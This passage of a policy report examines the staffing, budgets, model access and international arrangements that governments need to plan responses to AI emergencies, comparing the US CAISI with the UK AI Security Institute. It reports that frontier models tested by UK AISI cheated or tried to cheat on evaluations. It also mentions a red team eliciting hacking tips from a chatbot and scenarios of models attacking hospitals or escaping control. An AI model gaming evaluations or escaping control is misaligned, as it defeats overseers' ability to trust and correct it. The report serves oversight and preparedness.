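More countries can detect a problem than can respond to it. The numbers are rough because the second row combines four jobs, and a country could be good at one and bad at the rest. A secret plan would also not show up in the ratings, but hospitals and server companies would have to carry out part of any such plan, and they can't do that without seeing it.

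## The staff, money and access a planning body needs

In the hospital attack, a handful of technical experts would have to read the computer logs, judge whether an AI model was behind the intrusion, identify the model, and tell a minister whether its developer could switch it off, all within hours. A government that has a playbook but no such experts on its staff has to ask the developer, which may not know or may have reasons to keep quiet.

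### What each resource does for a plan

An agency needs technical staff even when good tests already exist. IFP says a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it, so evaluators have to experiment to find the setup that works best. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly or failed only because the question was flawed. An understaffed agency will tend to underestimate what models can do. Suppose a health ministry has promised to disconnect hospitals once a public model can take over their networks. Testers who haven't found the right setup will report that no model can do it, and the ministry will leave the hospitals connected.

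The agency also needs its own secure computing power. Testers who use a model on the developer's servers may reveal their questions to the company, so they can't ask about classified weapons designs there. During an attack, the government could also use its own computers to run a copy of a downloadable model and learn how it behaves, without asking anyone's permission.

Testers need security clearances to know what to look for. A biologist who can't see what intelligence agencies know about failed weapons programmes may test a model on steps that were never the hard part. In the United States, a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, and usually only citizens can get one, which rules out many AI researchers.

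Finally, someone has to take the test results to a person with the authority to order a response. The UK's AI Security Institute says its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so she can take a worrying result directly to the prime minister. Without such a connection, a warning may stay in a department whose minister has no power over hospitals or servers, and the plan can fail even though the testers did their job.

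### Access before release

A developer usually knows what a new model can do weeks before the public does, so testers with early access give planners more time to prepare. CAISI's predecessor signed the first American access agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, covering major new models before and after release. Those agreements, the three that followed in May 2026, and UK AISI's access are all voluntary.

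In September 2026, UK AISI temporarily lost early access to models after the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new ones until American agencies had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The administration then dropped the request, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer assume it will get early access.

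The seventeen-day gap lasted about as long as the whole dispute over Fable 5. If a developer had released a dangerous model during the gap, British officials would have started testing it only on the day of release, when criminals could also start using it. They could have tested the public version, but normally not a version with its safeguards removed, which testers use to learn what a jailbreak or a theft would expose. A plan's triggers should therefore not rely on early access. The plan could require a quick test on the day of release and a fuller one if the developer cooperates.

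Parliament could make access compulsory. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework. It also noted that UK AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

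The EU already has such a power, and the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them worked on the safety of these models, so it may not have enough people to use its legal powers fully.

A British law would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to refuse the White House's request in September. They might have complied anyway, because both are American companies and Anthropic had learned in June how quickly the US government could shut down its products. The law would be more useful when a developer is reluctant and no other government is telling it to refuse.

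### Models used only inside companies

Early access doesn't help with a model the developer isn't preparing to release. According to CNAS, the models companies used internally in early 2026 were about two months ahead of those available to the public. CNAS expects this gap to matter more as progress speeds up. Two months is long enough to draft a legal order or tell hospitals to check that their backups work, but too short to recruit and vet staff from scratch.

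Officials could learn about these models by requiring companies to report on them. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). These disclosures could be a useful signpost, since a developer whose models do more of its research may soon progress faster than planners have assumed.

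The government could also require reports from the AI companies it buys from. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the defence secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). The bill concerns commercial models already in use, but Congress could write a similar requirement for internal models. That requirement would not cover companies without defence contracts.

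Officials learn from reports only what a company has noticed and chosen to write down. No reporting rule would have made OpenAI notice the Hugging Face break-in sooner. Inspectors inside the company might have, but each developer would need several, with security clearances and enough skill to understand what they saw.

### CAISI and UK AISI compared

The United States has most of the leading developers and much the smaller testing body.

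| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million from Congress; about $15 million in 2026 including a loan | £66 million, or about $88 million |
| Staff | No permanent director since July 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |
| Computing power | No comparable published commitment | Priority access to over $2 billion of national computing facilities |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary; interrupted for 17 days in 2026 |
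| Access to internal models | No general right | No general right |
| Legal basis | Part of NIST, with no law of its own | Part of a government department, with no law of its own |
| Recent output | Tests for other agencies and a chemistry benchmark with a private partner; stopped publishing its model reports | Published evaluations, free testing software and joint work with other governments |

CNAS uses the lower American figure. IFP's figure of 15 million dollars includes half of a 10 million dollar loan that the center received from a federal technology fund to cover 2025 and 2026. IFP assumes that each employee costs about 350,000 dollars a year, with overheads. At that rate, 15 million dollars would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

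UK AISI's larger budget has produced visible results. Its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team shares such findings with the companies so they can strengthen their safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect. In June 2026 UK AISI also released part of the other software behind its tests.

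CAISI's recent work is harder to judge because it stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). State health departments and hospitals can't plan around results that only federal officials see. The center has continued some work, and in October its partnership with Scale AI produced DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

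Neither budget pays mainly for planning, since both bodies were set up to test models and study their risks.

### How much more CAISI would need

Most proposals would at least double CAISI's funding.

| Proposal | Yearly amount | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, June 2026 | $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | A starting point that its own sponsor called insufficient |
| IFP's "limited" CAISI | $26 million | Basic tests and standards, with little work abroad or with industry |
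| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | $11 million for existing work and $16 million for faster testing, Chinese models and tracking AI progress |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million | Every readiness task in the AI Action Plan |
| Withdrawn amendment to the House bill | $100 million | The bill gives the center too many duties for $20 million |

CNAS reports that its own analysts, IFP and the America First Policy Institute have recommended between 59 and 100 million dollars a year. IFP's calculation, the most detailed published, comes to 84 million. It includes 24.6 million for developing tests and standards, 13.7 million for running the tests and monitoring AI progress, 10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and 3.5 million for bringing experts into government. These four items total 52 million, which would pay for about 150 people if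 all of it went on staff. The other 32 million covers managers, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing.

IFP budgets computing at only 8 percent of staff and overhead costs, or between 5 and 6 million dollars. That could be too little if developers stopped lending testers their servers, or if a crisis forced the center to run several large models at once.

IFP based its staffing estimate partly on interviews with evaluation organisations and on the size of UK AISI, so the estimate assumes that UK AISI is about the right size. IFP also says that a center with UK AISI's share of government spending would receive 850 million dollars a year, which looks too high. UK AISI gets roughly one part in 20,000 of British public spending, and the same share of the roughly 7 trillion dollars the US federal government spends each year would be 350 million dollars.

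The difference between the two IFP budgets matters a great deal for emergencies, because the limited center could not afford to work AI-specific incident response into industry standards. The president's request, which predates Mythos, is only $1 million more than the limited center's budget. If Congress approves exactly that amount, CAISI will probably get better at spotting dangerous models but do little to prepare anyone to respond to them.

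Planners would cost much less than testers. Twenty of them would cost $7 million a year at IFP's rate, which would be a small addition to an $84 million budget but more than a third of the $20 million in the House bill. A center with only $20 million would probably cut planning first, because a late plan has no visible consequences until there is an emergency.

Congress doesn't have to supply all the money. IFP suggests moving funds within NIST, whose main research account holds about $1.1 billion, or letting other agencies pay CAISI for tests. It also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a charity that would let companies and philanthropists support CAISI's work. The foundation could raise money quickly, but CAISI shouldn't use donations to pay for tests of the donors' own models.

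### Hiring and keeping experts

IFP's model uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Leading AI developers pay experienced researchers several times that. IFP therefore wants CAISI to use special hiring rules that allow higher pay for senior staff. Higher pay would narrow the gap, but no government is likely to match the companies' offers.

UK AISI has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector. Its senior staff include people who have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team, studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The work is probably part of the attraction, since few other employers let a 25-year-old try to break the newest models from several companies.

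That attraction depends on access and stability, and CAISI has had little stability. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. Another agency, CISA, which would help defend the hospitals, lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

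Staff departures damage a plan in ways its budget doesn't show. The official who left may have been the only one who knew which engineer at a developer to call at night. A successor can read the plan in an afternoon but will need months to build the same contacts.

While agencies recruit, American law lets them borrow staff temporarily from universities, other organisations and one another. IFP considers these arrangements too piecemeal to sustain even a limited CAISI. Borrowed staff are better suited to short jobs, such as designing a biology test, than to running an office that must be staffed every weekend.

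People who move between government and industry also create conflicts of interest. Chi Onwurah, the committee chair, objected to Matt Clifford's new lobbying role at Anthropic in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from leaking. A planning body will face the same risk, because its staff will know how each developer's safeguards failed. It could require a waiting period before staff join a company they have tested, but a long one would deter some of the people it most wants to hire.

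### A reserve of experts

A government can call on some people in an emergency without employing them full-time. The US National Disaster Medical System enrols doctors and nurses as part-time federal employees, vets them beforehand and sends them to disasters. The EU has a similar reserve for cyberattacks, of private security companies that have agreed to help when a government asks.

An AI reserve could work in the same way. Suppose a government vetted 50 experts and paid each one 2,000 dollars a day for 15 days of training and practice a year (the numbers are invented). The reserve would cost 1.5 million dollars a year, about as much as four full-time employees at IFP's rate. The experts would also have their clearances before the attack began, and getting clearances is the slowest part of the process.

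The main difficulty in staffing an AI reserve is that many of the best candidates work for the companies that would be involved in an emergency. Their employers would need them at the same time, and an engineer from one developer might have to investigate a rival. The US Army faced a similar problem in 2025 when it commissioned four technology executives, including people from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as reserve officers. An AI reserve would be easier to trust if most members came from universities, non-profit testing groups and companies that use AI without developing it. Developers' engineers could then advise on their own company's models without judging whether the company was at fault.

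### What a founding law would change

No statute establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary can reorganise it without asking Congress. It has had three names since 2023. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the center in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

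A founding law would prevent an administration from abolishing the center on its own. It would also give the center a stronger claim to money, although Congress would still have to approve the amount each year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed raising the funding limit from $20 million to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. A tight cap could be as harmful as a small budget, because the center could not hire more specialists even when it had the money.

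Establishing an agency by law gives it only limited protection. Congress established CISA by law in 2018, and it still lost a third of its staff in one year. A law that creates a planning body also doesn't oblige developers to hand over models unless it gives the body the power to demand them. Legislators who want a planning body to last could include a minimum number of technical staff, a deadline for appointing a director and a duty to publish, so that outsiders would at least notice when an administration neglected it.

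Britain has also considered a founding law for UK AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described reports of a government bill that would have made companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned UK AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. In November 2026 the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. An arm's-length body could criticise ministers more freely, but it might lose some of the closeness to the prime minister that makes UK AISI useful in a crisis.

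In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including systems that might match or exceed human abilities, and develop policy on adopting such systems and controlling their risks. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and expires at the end of that year. Its members are senior officials with other jobs, and the order to create it is not evidence that it has done useful work. Its report could still help civilian planners if the Pentagon shares it, because hospitals and power companies will use many of the same models.

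The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The AI minister already attends Cabinet. Also on 30 November, UK AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026).

Unlike a testing institute, a Cabinet committee can make decisions that bind the whole government. It could settle in an hour whether the health ministry or the cyber agency leads the response to a hospital attack. But its members are ministers, who have neither the time nor the knowledge to draft a playbook, and the next prime minister could abolish it on taking office. It will matter for planning only if permanent officials bring it draft plans to approve and ministers make one of those officials responsible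 for carrying them out.

### Civilian or intelligence agency

CAISI belongs to an agency best known for measurement and technical standards. A civilian body like CAISI can publish its methods, hire people without clearances and work with universities. Companies may also share more with it, because it cannot punish them and has no intelligence officers who want to use their models.

Supporters of an intelligence agency can point out that the National Security Agency (NSA) has cleared staff, secure computers, long experience of breaking into networks and knowledge of which attacks foreign governments are attempting. A standards agency would take years to acquire these, so the NSA is a natural choice to develop the classified cyber test in the June executive order.

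But an intelligence agency also has a reason to keep dangerous discoveries to itself. The NSA knew for years about the software flaw that WannaCry later exploited, used it for spying, and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the agency's tools. An agency that discovers a model can find such flaws will be similarly tempted to use the model before warning anyone.

Secrecy also gives the government a monopoly on knowledge of what AI can do. If only officials with clearances see the results, they could exaggerate a danger to justify taking control of a company, or play one down to protect a company they favour. Outsiders would also have trouble catching honest mistakes. They could repeat most of the tests that Anthropic published in the Fable 5 dispute, but they could not have if both the tests and the models had been secret.

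Testers who rely on companies' goodwill may become reluctant to offend them. UK AISI's record is somewhat reassuring. In July 2026 it published evaluations in which every frontier model it tested had cheated or tried to, according to CNAS, and developers kept working with it. But outsiders can't know what it chose not to publish. A legal right of access would reduce this worry more than moving the institute to another department.

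The White House's growing role in CAISI adds a third option. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring the center more attention and money. Neither the critics nor the former officials cited a finding that anyone had changed.

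CAISI stopped publishing while it was still formally part of a civilian standards agency, so placing a center in a civilian agency doesn't guarantee openness. UK AISI, whose technology chief advises the prime minister, has continued to publish. Rules about publication therefore seem to matter more than an agency's place in the government. A law could require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, or to explain the delay to a committee of legislators with security clearances.

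Britain combines secret and public work in two ways. Its National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but gives public advice to hospitals and businesses. UK AISI is a civilian body that works with specialists elsewhere in government, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

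A civilian office should write the plan, with enough cleared staff to read secret test results and turn them into instructions that a hospital manager is allowed to see. Few people need to know exactly how a model might help someone make a pathogen, and an intelligence or defence laboratory can test for that. But hospitals, server companies and local officials have to carry out much of the response, and many of them have no clearances.

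## Drafting plans with companies and other governments

The office that writes an AI plan controls very little of what the plan depends on. In the hospital attack, the model runs on a server company's machines, some of which may be abroad, and a developer designed its safeguards. Officials can plan to cut off the model, but other organisations have to do it.

### Who knows what, and who can act

| Organisation | What it knows | What it can do | What it can't do alone |
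|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves, and who uses it through the company's own service | Switch off the model or block users on its own servers | See the harm in the hospitals, or stop a downloaded copy |
| Cloud and network operators | Who rents which machines, and where data flows | Isolate machines and cut connections | Tell which of a customer's programs is an AI model |
| Government agencies | Intelligence on attackers, and reports from victims | Order companies to act, warn the public and make arrests | Work out quickly what the model is doing |
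| Hospitals | Which records are locked and which patients are at risk | Disconnect and go back to paper | Find the source of the attack |
| Other governments | Which users and machines are on their territory | Give orders to companies there | Switch off a model that a foreign developer runs at home |

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst mismatch, in which developers usually see a dangerous event first but have the least reason to report it, while the people who could judge the harm can't see what caused it. Chatham House says energy, mining and telecommunications companies may also have important information in a crisis, so a contact list limited to AI developers would be too short.

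### What joint drafting adds to consultation

Governments usually consult companies by publishing a draft and inviting comments. This can work for a rule, when the government mainly needs to know whether companies can comply, but it works badly for a playbook that assigns tasks to companies, because a company can comment on a task without agreeing to carry it out.

Suppose the draft tells the server company to isolate the machines running the model. If engineers from the server company and the developer write that step together, the server company's engineer will point out that the company can't see which programs its customers run, so it needs network addresses and times to find the machines. The developer may store its records by account name and in a different time zone. The two engineers can agree in an afternoon on which records the developer will send and in what format. If they discovered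 the mismatch during an attack, it could delay them by several hours.

The participants would also leave with each other's phone numbers. Each organisation can then sign the steps assigned to it, which makes it harder to claim later that the job was someone else's, as Louisiana's transport department did after Hurricane Katrina. The disadvantage is that companies get more influence over the plan than they would through written comments.

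### How living wills work

Banking has the best-developed precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required large American banks to write resolution plans, known as living wills, describing how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. Banks draft the plans because they know best how their subsidiaries, contracts and computer systems fit together. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, then judge whether the plans are credible.

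In April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight most important American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). They split over two others, with one agency rejecting Goldman Sachs's plan and the other rejecting Morgan Stanley's. Neither rejected Citigroup's, though both found weaknesses in it. The five banks had until 1 October to fix the faults. If they didn't, the agencies could make them hold more capital or restrict their growth, and after two more years could make them sell parts of the business.

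Four of the five banks fixed the faults in their plans. Wells Fargo fixed only one of its three, so regulators barred it from setting up new international banks or buying non-bank companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). The other two faults concerned how its legal entities were structured and the services they shared, which anyone breaking up the bank would have to separate.

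In September 2026 the Fed and the FDIC found no formal deficiencies in the plans of 15 large banks but doubted whether American Express's plan would work, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*.

### What the bank failures of 2023 showed

None of the eight banks has failed since 2016, so nobody knows whether their plans would work. The 2023 failures were at smaller regional banks. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March, two days after announcing a large loss. Signature Bank failed on 12 March and First Republic in early May. According to Contino's *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*, these were three of the four largest bank failures in US history.

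In a speech, *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (Hill, 2025), Travis Hill, then acting head of the FDIC, said that selling a failed bank over a weekend is generally the best outcome, but that buyers need current figures before they will bid. A bank that can quickly fill an online data room is therefore more useful to the FDIC than one with a long strategy document. Hill also considers a list of key employees in a plan less useful than the ability to produce an accurate one on the day the bank fails.

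The regulator wasn't ready either. FDIC staff often needed days to compare bids because their computer model was outdated. The agency also took on 273 billion dollars of loans from the Federal Reserve, at a penalty rate that alone cost about 1 billion dollars. It didn't raise money more cheaply through another government body until six months after the first failures. *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (FDIC OIG, 2025), a report by the agency's inspector general, found shortcomings in its planning, training and exercises.

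Regulators first responded by asking banks for more information. Some plans now run to tens of thousands of pages, according to the American Banker opinion article *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness, not paperwork*. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting more than half of the required content from its own set of plans, which cover the insured bank rather than the whole company (Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*, 2026). The FDIC is also working on lower insurance charges for banks that can fill a data room quickly, according to Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026).

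Shorter plans are easier to keep current, but the FDIC has also stopped judging whether the plans in this set are credible. Hill calls that standard highly subjective. It may be, but in 2016 regulators used a similar standard to get four large banks to fix faults in their plans within six months.

### Which features would work for AI developers

An AI version of a living will would describe how a developer could withdraw a model quickly and who would be affected.

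| Feature of living wills | Would it work for AI? |
|---|---|
| The company drafts and an agency judges | Yes, if the agency has enough technical staff to spot a bad plan |
| Current data on demand | Yes: user logs, a list of places where the model runs, and the person on duty who can switch it off |
| A published summary | Yes, though more of the plan would have to stay secret |
| Penalties that increase in steps | Only if legislators create them |
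| Regulators take over a failed company | Mostly no: the developer is probably solvent, and few officials could run its systems |
| A weekend to carry out the plan | No: an attack may leave only hours |
| The company controls everything the plan covers | Not for downloadable models |

The data requirement is probably the easiest to copy. A government could ask each developer to show that it can list, within say two hours, every company hosting its model. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so reviewing their plans would take far fewer people than bank supervision does.

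Wells Fargo had a strong reason to fix its plan because regulators could stop it from expanding. CAISI could tell a developer that its plan was poor, but it can't impose a comparable legal penalty. The Commerce Department's export powers are much harsher, and a product ban would be too harsh for officials to threaten over a problem as small as an out-of-date contact list.

### Industry influence and supervised self-regulation

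Companies that help write a plan can shape it to suit themselves. A developer might push for a trigger that its own model will never meet, or for a reporting format that only a large company can afford. The danger is greater in AI than in banking because officials depend on developers for so much of their information.

The United States may give the industry a formal role. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of offering the model in the United States.

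Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, support the idea if the government gets the design right. They compare companies that pay for their own testing to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 crisis. They propose that only money from outside the industry fund the work of deciding what "safe" means, that companies pay for shared testing tools, and that independent institutions run the tests. Companies would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

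In October the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* applied the idea to the six companies that had signed the White House accord. It recommended that the body also include hospitals and banks that use AI, government laboratories and public interest groups. These members could complain publicly or to a government overseer if the companies rejected their advice. The body and the task force would jointly write procedures for notifying the government of serious incidents.

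This is a reasonable way to get technical work done. Companies have the engineers, and they can agree on a log format much faster than an agency can issue a regulation. But the comparison with FINRA makes the proposal look stronger than it is. FINRA has thousands of members, and most American brokers can't do business with the public without joining. If one of six AI companies left a voluntary body, the body might no longer cover the most dangerous model. The industry body should therefore stick to formats, contacts and shared tests, while officials accountable to the legislature decide when to act and what to order.

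### Trade secrets and antitrust law

A useful plan would describe how a developer's safeguards can fail and where its models run, information that rivals and foreign spies would like to have. Banks have a similar problem and divide their plans into two parts. Regulators publish one, as in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies post public sections of "targeted submissions" for eight firms* (2016), and keep the other confidential. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels for AI test results: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities.

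Developers may also worry about what the government will do with the information. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* warns that new federal rules will achieve little if the administration can still bypass them with export controls, as it did in June. A company that explains how to shut down its product is trusting officials not to misuse the information. Written limits on how officials may use it would make companies more willing to share it.

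Antitrust law is a different kind of obstacle because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. Developers that jointly promised to delay their next models could face lawsuits even if they meant well. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance that good-faith cooperation on keeping AI under control would not raise antitrust concerns. It also suggests widening the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats to cover AI risks.

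Both changes would make it safer for developers to warn each other about a jailbreak. They would help less with a joint delay, because federal guidance doesn't prevent customers or states from suing. A delay would be legally safer if the government ordered it under a statute, since each company would then be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

### Safety thresholds that differ and can't be checked

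Large developers publish their if-then commitments as safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that these policies differ widely and often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. This can make the thresholds hard for a government to use as triggers. The table summarises the thresholds for hacking.

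| Policy | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Remove existing limits on the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
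| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No threshold |

The same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold but not Google's, because OpenAI's is based on what the model can do and Google's on how much harm would follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies' policies also differ on how often to test and whether to delete a dangerous model or only pause development.

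Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

added harm = (attacks × chance of success × loss per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to break into hospitals, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If a public model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 percent, the expected loss rises to $600 million, so the model adds $400 million. The method then multiplies this $400 million by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model.

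| Release | Factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted partners only | 0.1 | $40 million |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 1 | $400 million |
| Anyone can download it | 2 | $800 million |

Under a common limit of $500 million, the developer could sell access to the model but couldn't let people download it without further safeguards. An auditor could check each number separately, which makes the numbers more useful than a phrase such as "severe scale".

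The real numbers are much less certain. The estimate of global cybercrime losses that Anterola and colleagues use ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and they chose most of the other values themselves as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any limit. For models that automate AI research, they propose a threshold based on how fast AI is improving, and this threshold already fits the wording of all three companies' policies. Governments could adopt the audit procedure now, but it is too early to write the figures into law.

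Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes the problem harder. The company dropped hacking as a category two months before it released Mythos, though it kept testing for hacking ability and later gave Fable 5 strong safeguards against hacking. The policy also makes slowing down depend on what rivals do, whereas earlier versions committed the company to pause if its own safeguards fell short. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its measures will protect society only if others take similar ones.

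A fair argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But a promise that depends on rivals is nearly impossible to enforce when no outsider can check what those rivals are doing. Suppose three developers would each delay a model for a month if the other two did the same. Each waits for the others, so none of them delays. A government could ask each company privately what it would accept, check its test results, and start the delay for all three on the same day. A national plan should include this step rather than count on any developer to stop alone.

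### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Governments also have to find conflicts between their laws in advance. Authorities had spent years preparing for the failure of a large international bank when Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023. One option was to make bondholders bear losses, but staff at the US securities regulator said this would have raised legal challenges under American law for bonds held by US investors. UBS bought Credit Suisse instead, and Hill says regulators were still working on the problem in October 2025. A plan to shut down a model in several countries could easily run into a similar conflict.

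Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) proposes that states draft AI agreements now and sign them when a crisis creates the political will. States would settle the main duties, the wording and the general approach to enforcement in advance. The rest would be in separate parts, so governments could use the ones that fitted the event, and existing bodies would enforce them. The paper's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A full draft existed years before countries agreed to it.

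The Kigali Amendment is good evidence that a draft can save time once countries want a deal. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, since no sudden disaster forced the agreement and governments already knew which gases they wanted to control. Chatham House's smaller proposals look easier to achieve. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis procedures to financial shocks caused by AI without a new treaty, and allied countries' AI institutes could form joint teams of experts.

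### Deciding when to call other countries

A ready-made agreement needs a rule for when to use it. Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria that officials apply in sequence to decide whether to escalate an incident for international coordination, alert other countries, or discard it. Officials escalate some events immediately, before anyone has shown harm, including a developer losing control of a model, the theft of a model's weights, and a model helping someone with a biological weapon. International health rules similarly require a country to report even one case of smallpox.

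Under this test, the Hugging Face break-in should have led to an international call as soon as OpenAI noticed it, although California's law may not have required a report. Officials also group incidents with the same cause, so minor computer faults at forty hospitals could count as one severe attack.

Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Discarding such cases is a weakness for emergency planning, because officials may not know for hours whether AI is behind an attack. The framework records how confident they are about the cause, but a plan should let them send a provisional alert while they find out. The test is also weak because it covered only ten cases, which Gomez and colleagues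 judged using their own criteria.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to reach a broad agreement on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims for a "Manchester Compact": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check them, and AI should serve the public good. UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

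The first aim may be impossible to guarantee. UK AISI says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Prompt reporting is much more practical. Governments could agree on one form, one deadline and an office in each country that answers at any hour. The published aims don't yet specify what a government must do after it receives a report.

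Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. G20 decisions require consensus, so either country could weaken the text or block it. Britain has decided to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is risky because UK AISI's access to models would stay voluntary during the talks.

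### A channel between the United States and China

The United States and China have reason to talk even if they agree on little else. An escaped model could attack both countries, and each might blame the other and retaliate. A message such as "this came from our territory, we did not order it, and we are trying to stop it" could prevent retaliation if the other side believed it.

Chinese leaders have shown some interest. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent loss of human control. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The agreement was short, and it was easy to accept because neither side had to reveal anything.

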